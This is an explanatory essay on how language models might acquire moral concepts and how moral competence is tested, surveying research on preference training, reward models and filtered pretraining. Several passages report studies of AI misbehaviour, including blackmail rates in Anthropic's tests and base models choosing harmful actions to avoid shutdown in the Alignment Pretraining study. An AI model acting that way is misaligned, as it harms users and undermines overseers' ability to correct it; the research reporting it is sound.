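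However, the character explanation limits what we can conclude from good behaviour, because a model that behaves well by playing an honest assistant may behave badly when a prompt gives it a different role. Anthropic found a small sign of a gap between the model and the character it plays. After training on documents about the constitution, models answered questions about what Claude believes differently from the same questions about what they themselves believe. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

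### Training on verdicts and training on reasons

The prisoner's dilemma experiment showed that the same rewards can fit two different principles. Including reasons in the training could help, because they indicate which features of the trained cases matter. This may be why Anthropic's examples of good conduct worked much better once they included ethical deliberation.

Those examples closely resembled the tests. With nearly three times as much of the same material, about 85 million tokens (words or word fragments), Anthropic reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 3% to about 1%. But it got the same result from only 3 million tokens of a very different kind, in which a user faced a moral dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on advice to other people thus changed how the model acted when it faced a dilemma itself. This model also did better on a broader automated assessment than the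 models trained on near-copies of the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The quality of the advice made most of the difference. Before training, Anthropic had a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. But the rewriting may have improved more than the reasons in the advice, and thoughtful advice also shows the model what kind of character would give it. So the experiment does not fully separate learning reasons from learning a character.

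All this was imitation training, but Anthropic says that it has used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects. It also tried choosing training examples with its preference model, the reward model from RLHF, but this worked even less well than keeping every example in which the assistant behaved properly. Anthropic thinks the preference model was poor at judging proper conduct in such situations. If so, the preference model's training on ordinary comparisons had not carried over to the new setting either.

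A study from the Anthropic Fellows Program separates reasons from verdicts more clearly. Anthropic says the researchers first trained two models to predict documents explaining why an AI should like certain cheeses. One model's documents appealed to affordability and the other's to support for America. The researchers then trained both models to imitate the same examples of preferring some cheeses to others, rather than training them on raters' comparisons. Each model extended its preferences in line with the reason given in its documents. We would expect the two models to choose differently between a cheap imported car and an expensive American one, for instance, although their training in what to choose was identical. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that models trained in this order also kept to their intended values better in situations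 that the training had not covered.

The design used with cheese could also be used for a moral question. Developers could teach one chatbot that false promises about parcels are wrong because they deceive people, teach another that such promises are bad for business, and train both on the same comparisons. The two should then disagree about a lie that no customer will discover. If they did, the comparisons alone would not have determined which concept each chatbot was using, and the explanation of why false promises are bad would have come from text.

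Values that a model learns from documents can also carry over to languages other than the one used in training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) examined models that had learned compassion for animals from documents and then received further supervised training. Models further trained on coding scored higher on a test of concern for animals than those further trained on general helpfulness, in every language tested. On a broader test of moral reasoning, the coding-trained models did better only in English. The researchers infer that the models had absorbed compassion more deeply than the gains in reasoning. A value that carries over to other languages does not depend on particular English words, though it may still be limited to the subject of animals.

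However, reasons do not always help. Liu and colleagues found that models gave verdicts closer to human verdicts if they first learned to name the moral concern at stake, such as fairness. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, this raised scores from 0.72 to 0.76 on one dataset and from 0.67 to 0.76 on the other. Having them first state a rule of thumb, such as that people should pay for damage they cause, gave a similar improvement on the first dataset but slightly lowered the score on the second.

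Rewarding a model for giving good reasons is riskier still, because somebody has to judge which reasons are good. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a form of preference-based training in which a model argues about moral dilemmas in a tournament and also picks the winners. Such a tournament may reward arguments for how they sound, so the researchers tested the model's moral judgement on problems outside the training. They found that training could make the model more consistent and decisive without improving its moral judgement.

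## What do tests of moral competence show?

A chatbot that tells a customer not to forge a reference may be responding to the fact that the forgery would deceive an employer, or may only be repeating advice that often follows such questions in its training text. Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a paper in *Nature* in 2026 about how to tell the difference. They define *moral performance* as producing morally appropriate answers, and *moral competence* as producing them because of the morally relevant considerations.

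*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* traces the distinction to Noam Chomsky, who separated what a speaker knows about her language from how she uses it on a particular occasion. When a person handles moral problems well, we usually infer that she understands them. That inference is riskier with a language model, which has processed far more moral advice than anyone could read. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the New York Times's Ethicist column. He still does not believe current AI systems have moral competence.

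### Why good answers can mislead

The *facsimile problem*, as Haas and colleagues call it, is the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from a good imitation of it. Moral test questions written for people are of little use here, because the questions and commentary on them are probably in the models' training text. Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial questions, which are new to the model and can't be answered well by predicting what people would like to hear.

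One example involves artificial insemination and tangled family relationships. In a case of this kind, an infertile man and his wife might have a son using sperm from the man's father. The husband would then be raising his own half-brother. A model that judges by resemblance might condemn the arrangement as incest, although the boy's biological parents are not related to each other.

According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues describe a case in which models gave different, sometimes opposite, answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. A test of moral competence should therefore repeat each scenario in several wordings and formats.

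A test must also account for what the paper calls *moral multidimensionality*, the way many considerations interact in a moral judgement. Lying to your husband is usually wrong, but not if you are planning his surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues suggest varying both morally relevant and irrelevant details in a scenario, and checking that the model's answers change only with the relevant ones. A chatbot that was merely averse to false statements would fail this test, just as it would fail when the novelist asks for a scene about a lying shopkeeper. But a model could have learned the surprise party exception separately because it is so familiar, so the relevant details also need to be unfamiliar.

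The last difficulty is pluralism. UAB Reporter describes the problem as variation in norms between cultures and areas of life, and says the researchers suggest a global effort to write culturally specific tests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* places the problem in the models, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives rather than from one stable point of view. These problems make each other worse. If a model gives different advice about caring for elderly parents in Seoul and in Stockholm, it may be responding to a real difference between the two societies, or it may just be imitating the norms of whichever society the prompt mentions. Testing whether the model can explain which facts about the two families justify the different advice, and whether its advice still differs when those facts are the same, would help distinguish the two.

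### Ready-made cases and cluttered ones

Most tests have not tried to separate competence from performance. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that these tests focus on whether models can match human judgements, which may not show whether the models have the moral reasoning they need in real use. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) takes its account of competence from their paper and from Haas and colleagues. On this account, a model must identify the morally relevant features of a situation and then reason from them to a sensible conclusion, so a test should examine both steps and not only whether the verdict is correct.

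Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) make a similar point with arithmetic in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller. They therefore asked six language models and a group of ordinary people to pick out the morally relevant features of each moral problem, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach an overall judgement, and identify any further information that would help. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each of these five tasks.

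The first experiment used 12 problems from published collections. In one, a technology reviewer must decide whether to criticise a product she thinks is poor and possibly harmful, or keep quiet to stay on good terms with the company. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of them.

Writers of problems like this one do much of the moral analysis for the reader. In a 2025 preprint of the same study, Kilov and colleagues explain that writers leave out irrelevant details such as the weather and brand names, use verbs such as "steal" and "lie" that already suggest a verdict, and finish with a question that makes it obvious a judgement is needed. Readers can also assume that anything the writer mentions is there for a reason. A model might do well on such problems by recognising the word "steal", without being able to recognise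 a theft that isn't labelled as one.

For the second experiment, the researchers started from unpublished stories about everyday situations and had GPT-4o rewrite them without morally loaded language. A moral philosopher then selected 12. According to the preprint, the researchers also deliberately included morally irrelevant details. Like preference training, the study used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn comparisons into scores. Applying the formula to the scores for picking out relevant features gives the chance that an assessor would prefer a model's answer to the human one:

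| Model | Published problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighing the features in the new problems. But none of the models differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, so they struggled mostly with noticing which features mattered and how much. Kilov and colleagues conclude that published tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning.

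The result is suggestive, but the gaps are modest and the two experiments differ in several ways. The new problems contained irrelevant details and also lacked loaded language, so we can't tell which change caused the drop. GPT-4o wrote the final text of problems that it then answered, which may have helped it. The researchers also compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers to each problem, which favoured the humans.

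The assessors' ratings are also open to doubt. In the second experiment, they also compared answers from professional moral philosophers and rated these no higher than the public's. Philosophers may be no better than anyone else at everyday problems, or the assessors may not have recognised better reasoning when they saw it. On average, 73% of the assessors agreed with the majority on each comparison. That is better than chance, but random clicking by the eight or nine people who judged each pair would still have produced about 64%.

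Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the assessors. This matters especially for models that have already had preference training, since it teaches them to write replies that win comparisons of this kind. A model might win on the published problems partly by writing well. Good writing is less likely to explain losses on the new problems, so the losses are probably better evidence about moral competence than the wins are.

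### The same features, a different verdict

More recent work suggests that irrelevant detail is less of an obstacle than it was for the models Kilov tested. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* added distracting text, irrelevant details and earlier chat messages to its cases, and found that models picked out largely the same morally relevant features as they did without these additions. This does not quite contradict Kilov's result, since a model could pick out the same features in both versions and still do worse than people. But it suggests that irrelevant detail was not the main reason for the drop in performance Kilov found, or that models have become better at ignoring it.

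*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) goes further and claims that models can now identify and weigh morally relevant facts at least as well as human experts. It also cites a study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. These findings are compatible, because a model asked to list what matters in a dispute over a refund might correctly leave out the customer's recent divorce, yet side with him more often when he mentions it. Such a model could identify relevant details when asked, but would not reliably use that ability when making judgements.

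### Nine models and three dilemmas

The most demanding recent test, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), examines what nine frontier models do, rather than what they say, as agents in three invented jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site where chemicals are starting to leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, the model must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already turned the plan down because of its cost. In the third, a prospective customer of a financial service asks what happens to her data, and the model can either tell her or just send a link to the privacy policy.

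The researchers thought that either choice was defensible in each job, so they did not mark the models' choices as right or wrong. They looked instead for four signs that a model was following some coherent policy:

- **Stability.** The model should make the same choice when only the wording changes.
- **Monotonicity.** As the stakes rise, the choice may change in one direction but should not go back and forth. For example, a model might recommend a plan that costs slightly more but not one that takes half the customer's pension. It should not then recommend one at a price in between that is higher than a price it has already rejected.
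- **Decisiveness.** The model should not choose one way half the time and the other way half the time when nothing has changed.
- **Pareto viability.** If everyone affected prefers one option and everyone in charge permits it, the model should choose it. The researchers tested this by adding, for instance, the manager's permission to stop the leak.

Each scenario had five wordings at each of five levels of seriousness, and each model faced all 25 combinations 100 times. With the extra runs for Pareto viability, each model made 10,500 decisions. No model behaved coherently in all three jobs, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another. In the worst case, rewording a scenario without changing its seriousness changed the rate at which a model took an action by 99 percentage points.

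Chance cannot explain a 99-point change. A model that would take an action half the time in the long run will typically take it in about 45 to 55 of 100 runs. The model wasn't simply undecided either, because it took the action nearly every time with one wording and hardly ever with another. However, this was the largest of many differences, and the scenarios were dilemmas in which a minor consideration might reasonably change the decision. It is also hard to rewrite a whole scenario without changing anything morally relevant. "The engineer asked for the code" and "the engineer begged for the code" describe much the same event, but the second might suggest a greater danger.

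If preference training had firmly connected these models' conduct to a concept such as *wrong* or *harmful*, we would expect their conduct to depend much more on the leak or the customer's confusion than on phrasing. The results are therefore evidence against a reliable connection, at least for models working as agents. They are weaker evidence about whether the models have the concept. A model may understand both that a chemical spill would be harmful and that it should follow its instructions, while the wording determines which consideration prevails. We would expect this if, as Millière observes, models have no dependable way of resolving conflicts between norms.

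Passing the test would not prove much either, because a simple program could pass all four parts without any idea of right and wrong. It would only need to recognise when everyone agreed and follow the rule "do what everyone wants and permits, and otherwise wait". Libert and colleagues accept something like this, since they describe their conditions as a floor for alignment and not a target. But they also suggest that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of thing that alignment can meaningfully apply to. Three dilemmas are a narrow basis for such a broad claim, since a person whose decisions in hard cases depend on how the cases are described may still be quite dependable in easy ones.

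### What models say and what they choose

Kilov and colleagues cite other research suggesting that models are better at discussing moral concepts than at applying them consistently in decisions. Harvard University's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) gives an example in which chatbots called tragic trade-offs very difficult but made nearly uniform choices. David Kidd, quoted in the article, compares them to a politician who pretends to agonise over competing claims and then acts predictably. He concludes that the chatbots, which he calls outdated, say the right things without any ethical sensitivity.

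That conclusion doesn't follow from the uniform choices alone. A judge may find a custody case agonising and still decide it the same way whenever the facts are the same. Libert and colleagues would give a model credit for this, because they treat consistent choices as a sign of a coherent policy. To find out whether the expressed difficulty means anything, we could change the considerations the chatbot mentions. Suppose it says it is torn between saving a young patient and one with three children to support. If it makes the same choice when the second patient has no children, and again when she has six, the children probably didn't influence the decision.

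A real gap between a model's reasons and its choices could have two explanations. The reasons may be imitations that play no part in the model's decisions, or the model may understand them but, like the swindler, not act on them. In the second case, the model should still apply those reasons correctly when it judges someone else's choice. Making a model more consistent would not necessarily solve either problem, as *Consistency Is Not Validity* found with its tournament of moral arguments.

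### Are newer models better?

Seth Lazar, who worked on both *Beyond Verdicts* and Kilov's study, is much more optimistic about the newest models. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he argues that they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person and seem to have the kind of moral perception that recently looked impossible for a machine. He says the best way to see this is to give a leading model a personal dilemma or philosophical puzzle with its reasoning mode on, and he warns against drawing conclusions from conversations with weaker models.

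That warning applies to much of the negative evidence. The six models in Kilov's study date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. The Harvard chatbots were out of date too. But talking to a model is a poor way to address the facsimile problem, because a very good imitation of moral reasoning would also be impressive in conversation. The claim in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that models match human experts supports Lazar better than impressions from conversation do.

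Newer models may well be good at saying what matters in a moral problem and still be unreliable when the problem comes up in the middle of a job. Libert and colleagues published their results in September 2026 and describe all nine of their models as frontier models, so the models' age does not obviously explain the results. Their agents also had to make a single decision under time pressure, whereas Lazar has in mind a model that reasons about a problem someone has given it.

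Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that tests published over the past three years define moral competence differently, which leads to different conclusions about what models can do. Some of the tests adapt questionnaires that psychologists designed for people. A model could do well on one of these and on Kilov's five tasks but badly in the chemical plant case, and the results would be consistent.

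### Which stage of training produced the ability?

Even a perfect result on all these tests would describe only the finished model. Suppose a chatbot notices that an elderly customer is confused, gives this as a reason not to sell her the expensive plan, and then doesn't sell it. It would act the same way whether it had learned that taking advantage of her would be wrong from its raters or from novels, news reports and consumer advice.

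To find out, researchers would need to give the same test to copies of one model saved after each stage of training, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy. Kilov's five tasks would suit this because they test noticing what matters morally separately from reaching a verdict. The base model might need a few worked examples so that it answers the question instead of continuing the story.

Failures are just as hard to trace to a particular stage of training. If raters like thorough answers, preference training may teach a model to mention every detail of a case, including the irrelevant ones. An assessor might then conclude that the model is bad at picking out what matters, even if the base model could do this and preference training changed only how much the model writes.

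## How do concepts shared by raters and models affect testing?

Suppose the shop's developers train their chatbot against false promises, and it then refuses to help a customer forge a reference because that would deceive an employer. The raters, the test writer and the marker all have the concept *dishonest*, and so do the people who wrote the chatbot's pretraining text. The chatbot could therefore pass the test using a concept it learned in pretraining, before any preference training.

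### Four ways in for a moral concept

The most obvious source is pretraining text, since base models can already tell moral material from other material, as Yu and colleagues found.

A concept can also come from the reward model, because developers usually make one by training a language model further, and the result keeps some of what the language model learned from text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They had each one score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a Gemma-based reward model had scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one had scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although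 the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Across 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama-based models tended to rank words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma-based models tended to rank words about relationships higher. The pattern was reversed in 27 negative versions, such as one about the worst thing ever, as we would expect if the two groups had different value biases.

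Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the base models. They then trained their own reward models on identical comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed only during about the first third of training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce that gap substantially, and this still did not close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen. The answers tested were mostly single words, and preferring freedom to love is a difference in values, not in concepts. But the experiment shows that a reward model's scores can reflect pretraining text as well as raters' judgments.

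Written instructions also rely on moral concepts that the reader already has. A rater told to prefer the less harmful reply has to supply her own idea of harm, and so does a language model doing her job. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, trained models with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest ones became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in things like power. Such a short principle can't explain what is good for people, so most of the explanation must have come from somewhere else. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), citing this work, points out that a model fills in the meaning of such a principle from its training data and may favour the perspectives that are common there.

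Finally, whoever marks a test may read her own concept into the answer. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing at more rabbits would not settle which. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that people and AI systems can share words without sharing concepts. It also mentions an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background. Anyone who tested it only on photographs of wolves in snow would have concluded that it could recognize wolves.

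An assessor who reads "that would be dishonest" will likewise tend to assume that the chatbot means what she means. This makes the facsimile problem worse. Replacing her with a language model does not help, because that model learned the word from the same kind of text. Recording what the chatbot does, such as whether it writes the forged letter, is safer because it leaves less to interpret.

### How shared concepts help a learner

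A learner who does not know how somebody understands a situation can easily misread her choices. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She would much rather go to a small bakery than to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. Alice doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knew will conclude that she prefers fast food.

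The standard way to infer preferences from behaviour makes this assumption. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(preference | route) ∝ P(route | preference) × P(preference)

Here the observer works out how likely each route would be for a person who sees the streets as they really are. Rane and colleagues add the person's own understanding of the streets as a second unknown:

P(preference, understanding | route) ∝ P(route | preference, understanding) × P(preference, understanding)

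They tested both methods on simulated people walking through three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow one. Some of the walls had gaps that a person might not notice. A simulated person who preferred pink but ignored the gaps could reach the pink goal in only one maze and went to the yellow goal in the other two.

A simplified calculation shows how the two methods can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose people go to their preferred goal nine times out of ten when they think they can reach it. If an observer assumes that this person saw the gaps, the probability of her record is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers pink and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers yellow. He will be 90% confident that she prefers yellow. But if she missed the gaps, yellow was her only choice in two of the mazes, and the probabilities are 0.9 for pink and 0.1 for yellow. An observer who initially thinks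 she is as likely to have missed the gaps as to have seen them will add the probabilities from both cases for each preference, and be 83% confident that she prefers pink.

The simulations came out the same way. The standard method was confidently wrong about this person, and the joint method was right. Rane and colleagues also cite a limit on how much worse an observer can do by ignoring people's understanding:

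loss ≤ γ × R / (1 − γ)² × D

R is the largest possible reward, D measures how far the person's picture of the world differs from the truth, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises γ / (1 − γ)² from 90 to 9,900, so a small misunderstanding can matter a lot in a long task. This is an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

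The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. At least 98% answered correctly in the three easy cases, and 70% did in the hard case, where the walker preferred pink but had missed the gaps. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one, but four points are very few for a correlation. Rane and colleagues conclude that people take account of one another's concepts, but missing a gap in a wall is closer to not knowing a fact than to lacking a concept. The instructions had also explained that some walkers might overlook the gaps and think a goal was out of reach, so the experiment does not show that people would have thought of this by themselves.

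Raters also misunderstand things. Suppose a rater believes a message's false claim that a discount ends tonight, and prefers the message for that reason. A model that assumed she knew the truth would learn that she approves of false urgency, but one that understood lying could consider that the lie may have fooled her. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for what the rater believed, so the model would already have to understand lying to make that correction.

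*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* shows another advantage of sharing people's concepts. Each agent received a fixed table, taken from a language model, of how similar its 50 possible actions were to one another. It practised on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps, earning rewards based on people's moral ratings, then chose among the other 25 without further learning. Agents whose tables were closer to human judgements of similarity earned more reward and chose fewer immoral actions, both during practice and afterwards.

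The paper's simplest theoretical case explains why. Suppose an agent knows the moral scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions, and a new action has similarity c to each of them. If the two known actions have similarity s to each other, and every action has similarity 1 to itself, the agent predicts that the new action's score will be

c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + s)

If stealing sweets scores −1, stealing a bicycle scores −2, c is 0.6 and s is 0.5, the agent predicts −1.2 for stealing a coat. If it wrongly sets c to 0.1, treating stealing a coat as hardly like the other thefts, it predicts −0.2 and may try it. Getting s wrong by the same amount changes the prediction less, since an s of 0 gives −1.8. The researchers found in both their general analysis and their experiments that the similarities between old and new actions matter most.

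The benefit extended to most of the ten values tested, including honesty and fairness. When agents had to learn how difficult actions were, it did not clearly extend to new actions, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person. When the reward depended only on the length of an action's description, some other similarities worked better than human-like ones. In simulations with deliberately corrupted tables, agents with poor enough similarities did worse than agents that used none. All 50 actions came from one category of a single collection, and the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the experiments cover only a small part of morality.

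They still clearly illustrate the difficulty with tests. The successful agents did well on 25 actions they had never tried, although their rewards could not change the table of similarities. Someone who saw only the rewards and results might have thought that the rewards had taught the agents what the immoral actions had in common. Preference training can change a language model's representations, so raters may sometimes teach it new similarities, but good performance on new cases does not show that they did.

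### An experiment with four models

Researchers would have to vary the pretraining text and the preference training separately to find out where a moral concept came from. The following design is an inference from the three hypotheses, not a published proposal. Researchers would pretrain one base model on ordinary text and another on the same text with the moral content replaced by an equal amount of other material. They would then make two copies of each model and train all four to answer questions, using examples without moral content. One copy from each pair would also get preference training, with the same comparisons for both.

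The comparisons should cover many kinds of wrongdoing, to give the creation hypothesis a fair chance, but leave out a few, such as cruel pranks, to use in the test. People should make the comparisons, since the experiment is about their approval, and direct preference optimisation would avoid a reward model that might bring in concepts from elsewhere. The replies should contain no moral words. If a preferred reply explained that forging a reference was dishonest, the model could learn the concept from the explanation instead of from the preference.

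A model that has never seen the word "wrong" cannot answer questions about it, so the researchers could invent a word, such as "blick", and show all four models the same few examples of actions that are and are not blick. They could then ask the models which is more plausible, "If lying to customers is blick, then getting a courier to lie to them is blick" or "If lying to customers is blick, then writing a novel about a liar is blick." They could also show the models replies that raters had preferred by mistake, such as the false claim about the discount, and ask whether those were blick.

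| Test | Creation hypothesis | Connection hypothesis | Case-by-case hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New cases:** does preference training make the model less willing to help with wrongs left out of the comparisons? | Yes, with either text | Yes with ordinary text, no with filtered text | No, with either text |
| **Conditionals:** can the model pick the sensible one? | Only after preference training, with either text | With ordinary text, before and after preference training; not with filtered text | Preference training makes no difference |
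| **Criticism of the trainers:** can the model recognise that raters preferred a wrong reply? | Only after preference training, with either text | With ordinary text, before and after preference training; not with filtered text | Preference training makes no difference |

Only the new cases distinguish the connection hypothesis from the case-by-case hypothesis, because both allow that the model learned the concept from ordinary text. The researchers should include harmless requests that resemble the wrongs, such as a request for a novel scene about a cruel prank, since a model that refused everything would otherwise seem to pass. Testing whether the model criticizes its trainers also matters, because if the filtered model handled new cases and conditionals after preference training but never disagreed with its raters, it might have acquired the concept *what raters dislike* rather than *wrong*.

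The results could also be mixed, with the ordinary base model passing the conditionals without any preference training and the filtered model passing them only after it. In that case, preference training could create a moral concept, contrary to the argument adapted from Hume, but an ordinary chatbot would have had the concept before that training.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, with discussion of AI in place of moral content. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and one on text with most discussion of AI removed. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, and they replaced this with repeats of the remaining text. They then asked the base models what an AI assistant would do in situations where misbehaving would benefit it, for example by letting it avoid a shutdown. The ordinary model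 chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time.

All the models then had the same imitation training and the same preference training, which used 270,000 comparisons. This weakened the effects of pretraining but did not remove them. The clearest case was a model whose pretraining text included many added stories and articles about well-behaved AIs. After the further training, it chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model given the same opening instructions.

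Tice and colleagues show that the four-model design is practical. Each base model took about 20,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers did not have enough computing time to repeat the runs with different random starting weights, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. They used one language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write their test questions and another, GPT-5.2, to validate them. This would be a weakness in a study of moral concepts, because both of these models would have learned those concepts from human text.

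### Removing moral content from text

Filtering would be the hardest step. Linguists have used a similar method, which *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls filtered corpus training, to study how models learn grammar. They remove every sentence that contains a particular construction, train a model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on the full corpus. If the model trained on the filtered corpus still handles the construction correctly, it may have learned the rule from other evidence.

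It may also have found examples that the filter missed. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a study that removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" and found that models could still learn the construction from related ones that remained. But in another study, which inserted invented words into the training text, models learned a rule from direct examples and not from indirect ones. This casts some doubt on whether the filtered models had generalised. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) found that some of the supposedly indirect evidence consisted of direct examples that the filter had missed. For instance, a filter meant to remove examples of agreement between words like "those" and their nouns left in "those products" because "products" was not on its list of nouns.

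A moral filter could miss much more. If researchers removed "wrong", "cruel" and "ought", the text would still contain "What a rotten thing to do", and stories in which a man sells the contents of a widow's parcel, his neighbours stop speaking to him and a court sends him to prison. To predict how such stories continue, a model would benefit from tracking which actions make people react in this way. The experiment would therefore not be on a model without moral content, though Hartley might find it interesting because it would test whether a learner can build a moral idea from associations with blame and punishment.

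The filter could be designed to remove too much rather than too little. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) took this approach with grammar, accepting the loss of some sentences that didn't need to be removed and checking a sample of the remaining text by hand. One of its filters removed only 0.067% of the sentences. Moral judgements are far more common than most grammatical constructions, so a strict moral filter might have to remove most novels, news, history and law. The resulting model might not know that poison kills, or what a promise is. If it then failed to object to a poisoning, its ignorance of poison would explain the failure just as well as its lack of the concept *wrong*.

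Finer filters reduce this damage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models by filtering individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. This weakened medical abilities as much as filtering whole documents did, with less harm to other abilities. *DETER* (2026) adds that filtering whole documents misses medical passages in the documents it keeps. A fine moral filter could delete "which was cruel of him" and keep the account of what he did. However, medicine is a fairly self-contained subject, while an account of a cruel act often makes the cruelty obvious without the comment.

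Rathi and Radford also report that developers can still align their filtered models on medical topics. So a model can apparently learn how to behave on a subject after losing much of its knowledge about it. Good behaviour from the filtered chatbot would therefore not be enough to show that it had acquired a moral concept.

Filtering out only *bad* text could cause a different problem by making a model's concept of badness less distinct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on clean web text with varying amounts of material from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. Probes identified toxic text somewhat more accurately from the activations of a model trained with 4chan material than from those of a model trained without it. Li and colleagues suggest that a network with little data on a subject represents it in directions that it also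 uses for unrelated things. A model that had read only about kind people might therefore have an unclear concept of cruelty, even if its training text was full of moral praise.

Their method could improve the four-model design. Researchers could train several base models with different amounts of moral text, and another with an equal amount of unrelated text removed. If preference training carried over better to new cases in models trained on more moral text, while the models' knowledge of poisons and promises stayed about the same, that text would be the likely source of the concept. This design would cost more, but it would not require a model with no moral content.

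A more drastic alternative is to avoid human language altogether. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes studying AI agents that develop their own language by interacting, so that none of it can come from human language. Such agents might develop a signal for others that take more than their share. But researchers, like Quine's linguist, might translate the signal as "cheat" when it only meant "keep away from this one".

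### The comparison with tests of consciousness

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the physicist Edwin Turner faced a similar difficulty when they proposed a test for conscious AI, described in Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*. The easiest questions are about whether the AI thinks of itself as anything more than its physical parts. Harder ones involve ideas such as two people swapping bodies or a mind surviving death, which Schneider and Turner think would be very hard to grasp without having had experiences. The hardest level would require the AI to come up with such an idea without human help.

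A system that has read what people write about consciousness could pass a test for consciousness by repeating it. Schneider and Turner therefore want to keep the AI from learning about consciousness or neuroscience until after the test. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the same point about existing systems in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023). LaMDA, a Google chatbot, claimed to be aware of its own existence, but its training text included a lot of human discussion of consciousness, so its claim is weak evidence that it was.

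Choosing a more factual body of text does not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) cites a question attributed to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether something like consciousness would emerge in a model whose training data never mentioned it. The paper suggests investigating this with WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia. But Wikipedia has long articles on both consciousness and ethics. Even a careful filter would leave descriptions of people who are in pain, fall in love or lie awake worrying, and a sceptic could say that the model had learned about experience from those descriptions.

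Schneider and Turner want to rule out every source of talk about consciousness except the system's own experience. The four-model experiment does not require the models to have any experience. The researchers deliberately give two of the models one kind of human input, the raters' preferences, to see what it adds. They also compare the models with one another, so they need not decide how impressive a single model's answers are.

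In both cases, though, failure is harder to interpret than success. Schneider and Turner say that a conscious AI might fail their test because it lacked the necessary language or concepts, as a baby or an animal would. Similarly, the filtered chatbot might fail to object to a cruel prank because it did not know that people mind being humiliated. The researchers would have to check that it could predict how the victim would feel before concluding that preference training had not given it a moral concept.
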